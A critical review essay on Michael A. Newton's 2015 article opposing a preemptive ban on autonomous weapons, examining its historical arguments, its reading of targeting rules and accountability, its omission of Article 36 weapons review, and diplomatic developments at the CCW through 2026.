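# Michael A. Newton's "Back to the Future" (2015) on Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict

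## The essay, its author and the debate of 2014

Michael A. Newton's *Back to the Future* (2015) is a 19-page essay on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, the rules on how parties to a war may fight. Lawyers also call these rules international humanitarian law, though Newton mostly uses the Latin name, *jus in bello*. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2014 a coalition of campaign groups and a few states wanted a treaty to prohibit such weapons before armies used them widely. Supporters called this a preemptive ban. Newton, an American law professor and former army lawyer, opposed it. He argued that a ban would probably fail, and that autonomous weapons, if engineers built them well, might help armies obey the law better than they do now.

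Much of the argument depends on a few rules that states set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. Military necessity allows the force an army reasonably needs for a lawful aim, within the limits of the other rules.

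Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats. Necessity is the reason to attack, and distinction allows an attack on the store but not on the flats. Precautions may require a smaller bomb, or a strike when most residents are out. If the expected deaths are still excessive, proportionality prohibits the attack.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Newton never mentions this legal check, known as weapons review.

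### The symposium and the author

The essay began as a paper for the Frederick K. Cox International Law Center's annual symposium, held at Case Western Reserve University on 5 September 2014, on the regulation of emerging military technologies. In their *Introduction* to the published papers, Mehlman and Vallejo (2015) describe four panels of speakers with contrasting views. The panels covered autonomous weapons, cyber warfare, military genomics and non-lethal weapons. Newton sat on the first with Gregory Noone and Heather Roff. His paper fills pages 5 to 23 of volume 47 of the university's *Journal of International Law*. One of its footnotes cites a press release of 3 December 2014, so he was still working on the text three months after the symposium.

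Noone wrote his contribution, *The Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Noone and Noone, 2015), with Diana Noone. It starts two pages after Newton's essay ends, and Mehlman and Vallejo describe it as proposing new ways to frame the dispute. Roff wrote on proportionality in the decision to go to war, a separate body of law from the one Newton discusses. Newton's footnotes cite neither Noone nor Roff, so someone who reads only his essay learns nothing of the exchange on the panel.

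Newton teaches at Vanderbilt University's law school, but he came to the subject from military practice. He served in the US Army for more than 21 years, according to *Michael A. Newton, JD*, an official biography from the U.S. Arctic Research Commission, a federal body to which he was later appointed. He began as an armor officer in 1984, moved into law, and was chief of operational law for the Army Special Forces Command during Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. In Haiti he organized training in human rights and rules of engagement for a multinational force. From January 1999 to August 2002 he advised the State Department's ambassador for war crimes issues. During that time he also helped negotiate the Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove for each offence.

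This history shows in the essay, where Newton keeps asking whether a tired and frightened soldier could apply a given rule. He also retells a dispute in the Elements of Crimes talks over wording that, in his view, would have exposed commanders to prosecution for good-faith judgments. He draws surprisingly little on his other recent work. He co-wrote *Proportionality in International Law* (2014), and whether a machine could weigh civilian harm against military advantage is one of the hardest problems his essay raises. Yet he cites the book only for a British general's 1905 remarks on how quickly the truth about a battle disappears.

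### The campaign for a ban

The public debate over these weapons was less than two years old when the symposium met. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a complete ban. That month the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, formed in April 2013 to press for the ban.

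Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, divides the campaign's legal case into several claims. Ban advocates said autonomous weapons would never be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or judge proportionality. They appealed to the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty passage that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Some doubted that courts could hold anyone accountable for a machine's war crime, and others argued that no one may lawfully delegate the decision to kill.

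Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, proposed a milder measure. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he urged every state to declare a national moratorium on the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on an international framework. The moratorium would leave open what the framework would allow. Heyns conceded that such weapons could foreseeably comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them. His deeper objection was that it might be morally wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average.

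Newton reads this report carelessly. He quotes its call for moratoria but leaves out the concession, and then complains of people "simply assuming" that autonomous weapons cannot be compatible with the laws of war. He puts in quotation marks a phrase about machines taking life-or-death decisions out of human hands and cites two paragraphs for it, but Heyns wrote there that "the matter" would be taken out of human hands if left too long to its own devices. Newton also uses "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably, although several of his objections, such as that determined states would cheat on a permanent prohibition, have less force against a temporary halt while states negotiate.

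### The Geneva meeting of May 2014

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and several governments replied that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the idea, but in November 2013 they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014.

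Newton writes that delegations from "some twenty-seven nations" attended. The true number was about three times as high. Crootof gives more than eighty states, citing the report of the meeting's chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2014), the Campaign's coordinator, quotes the UN unit that supports the treaty as counting 87 nations, a record for such a meeting. Elsewhere she counts 86 governments, 74 of which were parties or signatories to the treaty and 12 observers. The UN's press summary, UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), reports "record attendance" without a figure. Newton may have taken his number from the opening statements, which about 30 countries gave. His argument does not depend on the figure, but it makes a very well-attended meeting look minor.

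Only five participants called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Far more demanded that humans keep "meaningful" control over decisions to attack, which Wareham describes as the main point of common ground. The United States preferred the Pentagon's word, "appropriate". Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, add that Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development. Spain called this premature, and France objected that it would hamper civilian research. Many delegations at the meeting Newton describes also stressed the need for legal review, and Germany specifically suggested further discussion of Article 36, the rule he leaves out. That November, states agreed to meet again in April 2015, and the talks have continued since.

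Newton says that the passionate positions on both sides had "almost entirely avoided" the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. That overstates the novelty of his essay. At the Geneva meeting, the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated this question. According to Wareham, Arkin said that the technology could save civilian lives "if properly developed and deployed", because robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. The Czech Republic told the same meeting that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. Heyns had also set out the humanitarian case in 2013, citing Arkin and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. In his own last paragraph, Newton says that autonomous weapons, "properly developed and deployed", could strengthen compliance with the law. Arkin shared that hope but favored a different policy. He thought a ban premature but supported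 a moratorium, and he opposed deployment until the weapons could comply with the law.

### A subject without a definition

Newton never defines an autonomous weapon, although definitions were available. Heyns defines one as a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and notes that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed this definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross met with experts in March 2014. In a report that Newton cites, it observed that states had not agreed on a definition and adopted a working one for the meeting (ICRC, 2014). In fairness to Newton, France and the United States both told the Geneva meeting that it was too early to settle on a definition.

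The gap weakens the essay in two places. Newton writes throughout about autonomous weapons as future weapons. Crootof defines them as weapons that can independently select and engage targets, based on information they gather and constraints people have programmed into them, and she concludes that several armies already have them. Her examples include Israeli and British fire-and-forget missiles and Chinese and Russian sea mines. If she is right, a ban would not be preemptive. That would help Newton in one respect, since states seldom give up useful weapons they already own, but it would also mean that he did not look at some of the evidence available in 2014 about how such weapons behave.

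Some of the benefits Newton hopes for come from units that speak different languages sharing information instantly, and some from a weapon that cancels its attack when a scan of the target's eye does not match. A drone with a human pilot could have both capabilities, so the lack of a definition also makes it hard to say how much of the gain would come from removing the human and how much from better sensors and communications.

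### The thesis in outline

Newton builds his case in four steps, starting with history. He argues that the law of armed conflict changes after weapons do, and that states have seldom banned a whole class of weapons in advance. His main modern example is the bombing of entire cities in the Second World War. States later adopted a rule that forbids attackers to treat a city as a single target and requires them to assess each military objective in it separately. Newton expects lawyers to work out the rules for autonomous weapons in the same way, as they learn what the weapons can do.

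Newton then argues that no total ban has ever fully changed what states do by itself, because some states gain by ignoring it, and he offers the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a warning. He says a ban on autonomous weapons might even encourage research by the governments and armed groups that care least about the law. He also finds nothing in diplomatic history or state practice since 1899 that would let a passage as vague as the Martens Clause justify a ban on a developing technology.

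Even if all of this is correct, it would show only that some would evade a ban and that existing law does not require one. The final step is meant to give a reason to want the weapons. Newton names three benefits that researchers should pursue: sharper distinction between civilians and lawful targets, stronger deterrence of war crimes by non-state armed groups, and a less destructive way to fight in cities. He wants people to describe the goal "early enough to actually shape innovation", which fits poorly with his first step, where law follows technology. It is also close to Heyns's reason for acting before the weapons arrived.

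Newton makes the benefits conditional on engineers overcoming the "foreseeable technological barriers" to the complex decisions that good-faith compliance with the law requires. He admits that such fine-grained reasoning seems almost unimaginable in a computer, but answers that nobody in 1977 foresaw the internet either. He makes a larger admission in the essay's second sentence, that autonomous weapons might become so common and "so uncontrollable" that human decision-making no longer sets an outer limit to war. More accurate targeting would not remove that danger, and none of the three benefits addresses it. Newton relies on the weapons being "fully vetted and field-tested", but he does not say who should vet them or what tests they would have to pass.

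## The case against a preemptive ban

Newton's oldest historical example is from 1139, when the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, condemned the crossbow as "hateful to God". Like the legal historian G.I.A.D. Draper, whom he follows here, Newton attributes the ban to social rank, since a commoner with a crossbow could kill a knight. He says the ban lapsed once firearms made it pointless, and takes this as a sign that law and technology reach a new balance over time.

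The ban failed, but not because of gunpowder. European armies went on hiring crossbowmen for some three centuries after the council. A crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England in 1199, and Genoese crossbowmen fought for France at Crécy in 1346. The ban was also not preemptive, because crossbows were already in use in 1139. The example suggests that rulers will not obey a church council that tells them to give up a useful weapon they already own. It is much weaker evidence about a treaty that governments negotiate themselves, before their armies depend on the weapon.

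### The bombed cities

Newton's example of the bombed cities is stronger. He is right that the experience of the Second World War produced the 1977 rule against treating a city as a single target (Article 51 of Additional Protocol I). His footnote quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which connects the wording to public criticism of such bombing. But the drafters restricted how bombers could be used without banning them. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would limit where, when and against what an army may activate them. The example therefore supports regulating these weapons more than it supports leaving them alone.

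The rule also came 32 years after the war ended. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed around 100,000 people, and the commentary Newton quotes also mentions examples from "some more recent conflicts". As early as 1923, a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules that would have prohibited the bombing of cities far from the fighting on land, but governments never turned the draft into a treaty. Nobody can know whether governments would have obeyed a binding version. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade attacks on undefended towns, and they protected very few people in the 1940s. Newton presents this history as reassuring, but the law adapted too late for the people in the bombed cities.

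### The Shimoda judgment

In *Shimoda v. The State* (1963), survivors of the atomic bombings sued the Japanese government. The Tokyo District Court held that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, although no treaty mentioned atomic weapons. It dismissed the claims because, in its view, individuals had no right to damages under international law. The court relied mainly on the prohibition of indiscriminate bombardment of undefended cities, and added that the bombs caused unnecessary suffering. Newton instead describes the holding as one about disproportionate attacks.

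Newton quotes the court's reasoning at length. The court held that a new weapon is lawful until international law prohibits it, but that judges may infer a prohibition that is not express, either by analogy from existing rules or from the principles behind them. For Newton, this shows that the law of armed conflict has never yielded to whoever has the better technology.

The passage is awkward for Newton's next argument, that the general principles in the Martens Clause cannot support a ban on autonomous weapons. If a court can find the use of a new weapon unlawful based on general principles, the absence of a treaty does not settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful. The conflict is only partial, though, because the Tokyo judges ruled on two past attacks and did not forbid anyone to build or own atomic bombs. *Shimoda* supports the view that some uses of autonomous weapons would be illegal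 without a new treaty, and a government could apply the same principles earlier, in a weapons review. A general ban on developing the weapons would need more support than the case provides.

### Landmines and the argument from cheating

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, is the only modern weapons ban whose results Newton discusses. He writes of a "minimal decline in landmine use worldwide" over two decades, but his footnote does not support the claim. It cites an International Campaign to Ban Landmines press release titled *Sharp Drop in Landmine Casualties*. According to Newton's summary, deaths had fallen to their lowest level since tracking began in 1999. He adds that 56 states still had active mines. Neither figure measures use, and a country can remain contaminated for decades after it stops laying mines. *Landmine Monitor 2014*, the survey behind the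 press release, found only two recognized governments, Syria's and Myanmar's, laying new anti-personnel mines in the preceding year.

Events since then fit Newton's argument better. *Landmine Monitor 2025* recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2024, nearly twice the 3,308 recorded for 2013. Russia, which never joined the convention, has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. These states border a powerful country outside the treaty and concluded that it had become too dangerous to remain bound, which is close to what one would expect from Newton's argument. However, the five that withdrew did so openly and under the convention's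 own procedure instead of cheating, and most of the world's states remain members.

Newton also points to improvised explosive devices, which he calls the "functional equivalent" of landmines. The landmine convention covers such a device if the victim sets it off, but not if a fighter detonates it by remote control. Insurgents, who cannot join the treaty, planted most of the devices used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The spread of these devices shows that a treaty among states does not disarm armed groups, but the treaty may still have changed how states behaved.

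Newton concludes from this history that total bans have never been "wholly effective" on their own. He is right, but the same is true of the rules of distinction and proportionality, which armies violate in most wars and which Newton wants to strengthen. To show that a ban does no good, he would have to compare the record with what states would probably have done without one. Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once manufactured mines have stopped. The United States never joined, and it agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, but it had used almost none itself for three decades. Some of this might have happened without the convention, but it is hard to believe that all of it would have.

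Newton's point about the "disproportionate advantages" open to a state that ignores a ban is stronger, though he does not develop it. Giving up anti-personnel mines leaves an army only moderately worse off, but an army without autonomous weapons may not be able to cope with enemy drones that react faster than any human operator. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. These are serious reasons to doubt that a total ban would last.

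Newton's claim that a ban might spur research by lawless states and armed groups is weaker. They have every reason to want the weapons whether or not a treaty exists. Without a ban, manufacturers would produce more of them, and the weapons would become cheaper to buy and easier to steal or copy.

### A preemptive ban that Newton omits

In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986. By 1995 several countries had worked on such weapons and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army had used them widely. The United States gave up its own program and, in 2009, joined the protocol. Nobody has documented regular use of blinding lasers in war since.

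Newton discusses the treaty this protocol belongs to but never mentions the protocol itself. The protocol does not fit the "consistent pattern" he sees of law following technology, and it came from the same forum where states were discussing autonomous weapons as he wrote.

The preemptive ban on blinding lasers is a narrow precedent. The protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy, so they lost little by accepting it. Crootof doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed and has argued that blinding lasers are a poor model for one. They were a single type of device with limited military value, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to a missile, a mine, a drone or a ship.

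### What the Martens Clause can support

The protocol also matters for Newton's argument that the Martens Clause does not justify a ban. He explains that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the wording in 1899 as a compromise in a dispute over the relationship between civilians and combatants. Later treaties repeated it, and a version appears in the CCW's preamble, which does not bind states. To show the clause's weakness, Newton quotes the international judges Theodor Meron, who doubted that it had ever influenced a battlefield, and Antonio Cassese, who counted it among the "legal myths of the international community". Newton finds no diplomatic history or state practice to support a ban based on the clause, and he calls such a ban "unprecedented and unwarranted".

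The Red Cross's statement to the May 2014 meeting called it "perhaps the most fundamental question" whether autonomous weapons are compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Newton introduces this as something the organization had come to "conclude", but the statement raised a question and did not quite make the argument he rejects. A 2018 Red Cross paper on ethics argued that both standards require people to keep a real part in decisions to use force. In 2021 the organization recommended new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and would restrict the rest. The recommendation would be unnecessary if the clause already outlawed these weapons.

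Human Rights Watch went further in *Heed the Call* (2018), arguing that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would fail both of the clause's standards. It argued that humanity requires compassion and respect for human dignity, which a machine cannot have. As evidence of the public conscience, it cited opinion polls and the objections of governments, scientists and religious leaders. It too concluded that states should write a treaty. The group also cited diplomatic history that Newton could not find, in which governments and experts appealed to humanity and the public conscience during the debates that led to the blinding-laser protocol.

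Both sides can cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It described the Martens Clause as an effective means of dealing with "the rapid evolution of military technology", but the judges did not find that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. Newton is right that if the clause could not secure a general prohibition there, it is unlikely to secure one for a category as varied as autonomous weapons. But states can negotiate a ban even if the clause does not itself prohibit these weapons. They may ban a weapon because the public finds it repugnant, and there is a precedent for invoking the clause in support of such a ban.

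### The forecast and the record

Newton ends by predicting that, because any ban would come out of "a long diplomatic process", its text would be poor, states would apply it only intermittently, and anyone with a motive would undermine it.

He was right about the time it would take. After further informal meetings in 2015 and 2016, members of the CCW set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, but a review conference in 2021 failed to agree on treaty negotiations. In 2023 states asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, began circulating a draft known as the rolling text in 2024. In September 2025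 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 took that view. France and the United States had called a definition of the weapons premature in 2014, but on 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Support for a treaty grew much faster than the talks advanced. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed the 2026 resolution. These resolutions are not binding, and voting for them does not mean voting for a ban. The United States also moved in the other direction, voting for the 2023 resolution and against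 the one in 2025.

The main test was the CCW's review conference in November 2026, where seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favor of such rules at 98. Only five participants had called for a ban in May 2014, but the figures are not directly comparable because a binding instrument could regulate the weapons without banning all of them.

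In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the draft's wording changed over the final night. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

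States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument, but they have not decided what legal force it will have. The ICRC (2026) regretted that they had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, which may partly explain the ministry's positive view. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

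Newton's forecast of a weak text has also held so far, but his explanation for it is doubtful. He treats a weak text as the natural result of long diplomacy, but in Geneva the cause was a consensus rule combined with opposition from a few military powers. The landmine negotiations show how much the forum matters. In May 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on restrictions. That October Canada invited willing governments to draft a full ban elsewhere, and they signed the Ottawa Convention fourteen months later. Its text was strong, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now face much the same choice, and Løvold expects them to leave the CCW. Nobody can yet test the rest of Newton's forecast, that compliance would be poor, because there is no treaty.

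The same record counts against Newton's confidence that the law would adapt by itself. He expected legal debates to follow new capabilities "as night follows day", and they did, but they have not produced binding rules specific to these weapons. By late 2026, activists were reporting that armies in a few conflicts had already used drones able to strike independently. Newton's best example of adaptation, the 1977 rule on bombing, came out of a long treaty conference, so he cannot easily rely on treaty negotiation to update the law and also dismiss it as a way to ban a weapon.

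During the week of the Geneva conference, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, AI would be kept "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon, even if the weapon chooses every target. Meanwhile, in Geneva, the United States was opposing a mandate to negotiate rules that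 could have made such a promise precise and binding.

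## How the essay reads the rules on attack, and the weapons review it omits

Newton calls the law of armed conflict "permissive", meaning that fighters do not need separate authority each time they use force. They may use the force that a military objective reasonably requires, unless a rule forbids the target, the purpose or the method. Human rights law is much stricter about killing. Newton attributes this difference to the conditions of combat, where fighters must apply the rules while exhausted and afraid, and much of their information is incomplete or wrong.

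For the same reason, many of the rules set a standard and leave fighters to work out how to meet it at the time. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, which protocols to the CCW define as those practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. A commander with a surveillance drone and an hour to spare must check a target more thoroughly than one under fire with binoculars. Newton adds that commanders must act in good faith on the information reasonably available, and that the benchmark is the view of a reasonable fighter. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test to proportionality in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

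Newton's account is fair up to this point, but he goes too far when he calls the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm and give warning "permissive duties". These duties are compulsory, though circumstances affect how much an attacker has to do. Most of his examples of loose wording come from provisions on medical care for the wounded, the location of hospitals and the teaching of the treaty, which have little to do with attacks.

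### The dispute over "imperative" necessity

Newton uses the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, to show how much room the law should leave for judgment. The Statute makes it a war crime to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it, wording that dates from 1899. When governments later drafted the Elements of Crimes, some civilian delegates proposed that only "imperative military necessity" should justify a seizure. Newton objects that this would have added a second threshold to the first and exposed commanders to prosecution for decisions made in good faith. He calls the proposed wording "wholly subjective and unworkable". The final text refers to military necessity but omits the word "imperative".

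Newton has a point about hindsight, since a court judging years later can easily underrate the pressure on a commander. But the Statute already contained the word "imperatively", so the delegates could answer that they were repeating its threshold and not raising it. The phrase he finds unworkable also appears in Additional Protocol I, and he quotes it two pages earlier as an ordinary exception. His footnote cites Article 55(5), which does not exist. The phrase is in Article 54(5), which lets a state defending its own territory against invasion destroy food and water supplies there.

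### The judgment objection and Newton's reply

The more the law depends on the good-faith judgment of a reasonable person, the harder it is to see how a machine could apply it. Newton recognizes this, calling the law of targeting a "seemingly insurmountable barrier" to weapons run by computers and saying that the good-faith standard "seemingly requires human judgment". This is a better argument against the weapons than one based on the Martens Clause, because it relies on specific rules that already bind attackers.

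Newton replies that machines might one day do this reasoning "free from passions, prejudices, or external pressures", and that linked weapons could instantly share what they detect and change tactics as the situation changed. Compliance might then improve "statistically". In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also support the point about passion. They argue that much of the law exists to deal with the effects of soldiers' fear and anger, so removing those emotions from decisions to fire could protect civilians.

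Calm is useful, but it does not make up for the missing judgment, and a machine that feels no fear may still mistake a length of pipe for a mortar. Software can also carry prejudice, and *Warfare* (2026) lists bias, hacking and programming errors among the weaknesses of such systems. Because networked weapons share information instantly, if one misidentifies a vehicle, all of them may act on the error within seconds. Even if Newton's statistical claim is true, it does not settle whether a particular attack was lawful, because the rules apply to each attack separately.

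Newton writes as if the machine had to make the judgment, but a commander can make much of it beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out some of the technical tasks. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog, opposes a ban but also relies on commanders, arguing that they can use these weapons lawfully if they know what the weapons are likely to do. It adds that they should generally not send them on long unsupervised missions into unknown territory. On this view, the commander must be able to predict the machine's behavior well enough to make a reasonable decision, but the machine itself does not have to be reasonable.

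### Who is responsible when a machine errs

Newton grants that nobody can prosecute a machine and that the link to programmers or policy makers is "too attenuated to support liability". His answer to this accountability problem is that technology may make compliance "far more regularized". Fewer violations would be a gain, but this does not settle who is responsible for those that still occur.

Newton also leaves out the person who sends the weapon into battle. His footnote on accountability cites Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), which notes that people must still set a fully autonomous weapon's parameters and decide to use it in a particular place. *Warfare* likewise suggests that an operator who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, which cannot have criminal intent.

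Convicting that operator could still be difficult. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that an attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes, which Newton helped negotiate, adds that the accused must personally have made that value judgment. A commander who left the weighing to a machine may never have made that judgment. Newton also wants to shield good-faith decisions from prosecution, which would protect this commander too, so his two positions together leave a wide gap in accountability.

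States can be liable without any criminal conviction. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for violations by its armed forces and, where appropriate, requires it to pay compensation. Newton does not mention this. Crootof later proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons that no individual had intended.

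### What the footnotes support

Newton says that the principle of distinction is subject to "no caveats or carve outs", and cites Article 44(3) of the Protocol. That article requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians, but it contains an exception. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, fighters remain combatants if they carry their weapons openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. The Reagan administration objected to this exception in 1987, when explaining why it would not seek ratification.

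The rule on attackers that Newton needed is in Article 48. He would have had to qualify it even with the right citation, because Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. This exception is especially hard for a machine to apply, since it would have to recognize when a civilian joins the fighting and when that person stops. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies Articles 51 and 57 as particularly relevant to autonomous weapons, but Newton cites Article 51 only for the rule on bombing cities.

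When discussing proportionality, Newton cites three parts of Article 57, which require attackers to verify the target, minimize civilian harm and give warning. He omits the proportionality test, which comes directly after the second of these, and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Later, when he imagines a strike on a terrorist among human shields, he hopes that it would not cause "clearly excessive" damage. That is the Rome Statute's threshold for a crime, whereas the Protocol forbids any excessive harm.

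The omission makes the machine's task look easier than it is. Better sensors would help with the duties Newton cites, but the omitted test requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.

### A mortar beside an apartment block

An invented case shows the difference. Three fighters in the courtyard of an occupied apartment block are firing a mortar at a bridge that the opposing army's soldiers must cross in twenty minutes. That army has an autonomous drone overhead, armed with one small guided warhead.

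The army must first verify the target. Radar can trace a mortar shell back to roughly where the crew fired it, which is close to Newton's idea of using "weapons signatures" to find the source of an attack. But the crew may have left since then, and the figures in the courtyard may be residents who came out to look. One of the fighters may be wounded and out of the fight, in which case the law forbids targeting him. The drone would need to recognize the mortar, tell the crew from bystanders and detect signs of injury or surrender. It would also need to measure reliably how uncertain its identifications are, because the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure.

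The army then has to choose a weapon. It might use the drone, artillery or a sniper, or wait until the crew moves away from the building. Someone has to judge which option would endanger the fewest residents and still stop the mortar in time. A machine making that judgment would need to know how far fragments travel, what the walls can withstand and which other weapons are within reach. A drone with a single warhead can only fire or hold back, so whoever launched it has already made most of this choice.

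Suppose the warhead would probably kill the crew but might also kill two people on the ground floor. Proportionality then requires comparing that expected harm with the military value of silencing the mortar. Software may be able to estimate the harm if it has good information about who is at home. The military value depends on the commander's plan. If the commander postpones the crossing until the next day, an immediate strike becomes much less valuable, even though the drone's sensors detect no change. The machine would therefore need current information about the plan and some way to weigh the strike's value against two lives, and no treaty provides a formula for that.

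A commander could set a limit on expected civilian harm in advance. Anderson and colleagues describe a possible weapon that fires by itself but waits for higher authority when its estimate of civilian harm exceeds such a limit. When they wrote in 2014, no weapon could make such estimates as part of its own targeting decisions. The commander would still have to choose the limit for this crossing and change it if the plan changed.

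Finally, the Protocol requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Here a warning would probably let the crew escape with the mortar or fire it sooner, so the army may be justified in giving none. If the target were a weapons store that nobody could move quickly, the army would probably have to warn the residents. A machine would need to tell these cases apart, have a way to reach the residents and judge whether they could leave safely.

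Once the strike is under way, the drone may have an advantage over artillery because it can watch until the last moment and turn aside if a child runs into the courtyard, whereas a gun crew cannot recall a shell. This supports Newton's hope for more precise attacks, though a piloted drone could do the same.

### The missing rule on weapons review

Newton never mentions Article 36. He comes nearest to it with the phrase "fully vetted and field-tested", which he uses in the abstract and again when he introduces the three benefits.

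Article 36 would have given Newton's condition some legal content. The duty to review a weapon begins while a state is still studying or developing it. Reviewers first look for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. With an ordinary bomb, the commander answers most of the remaining questions. An autonomous weapon does part of the commander's work, so reviewers must also ask how well it does that work where the army expects to use it.

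The weapons review rule would have helped Newton argue that states can reject unlawful weapons one by one without a general ban. It would also have complicated his account of law following technology, because it applies while engineers are still designing the weapon. But the review is a fairly weak safeguard. Each state reviews its own weapons without outside inspection and need not publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a standing review procedure.

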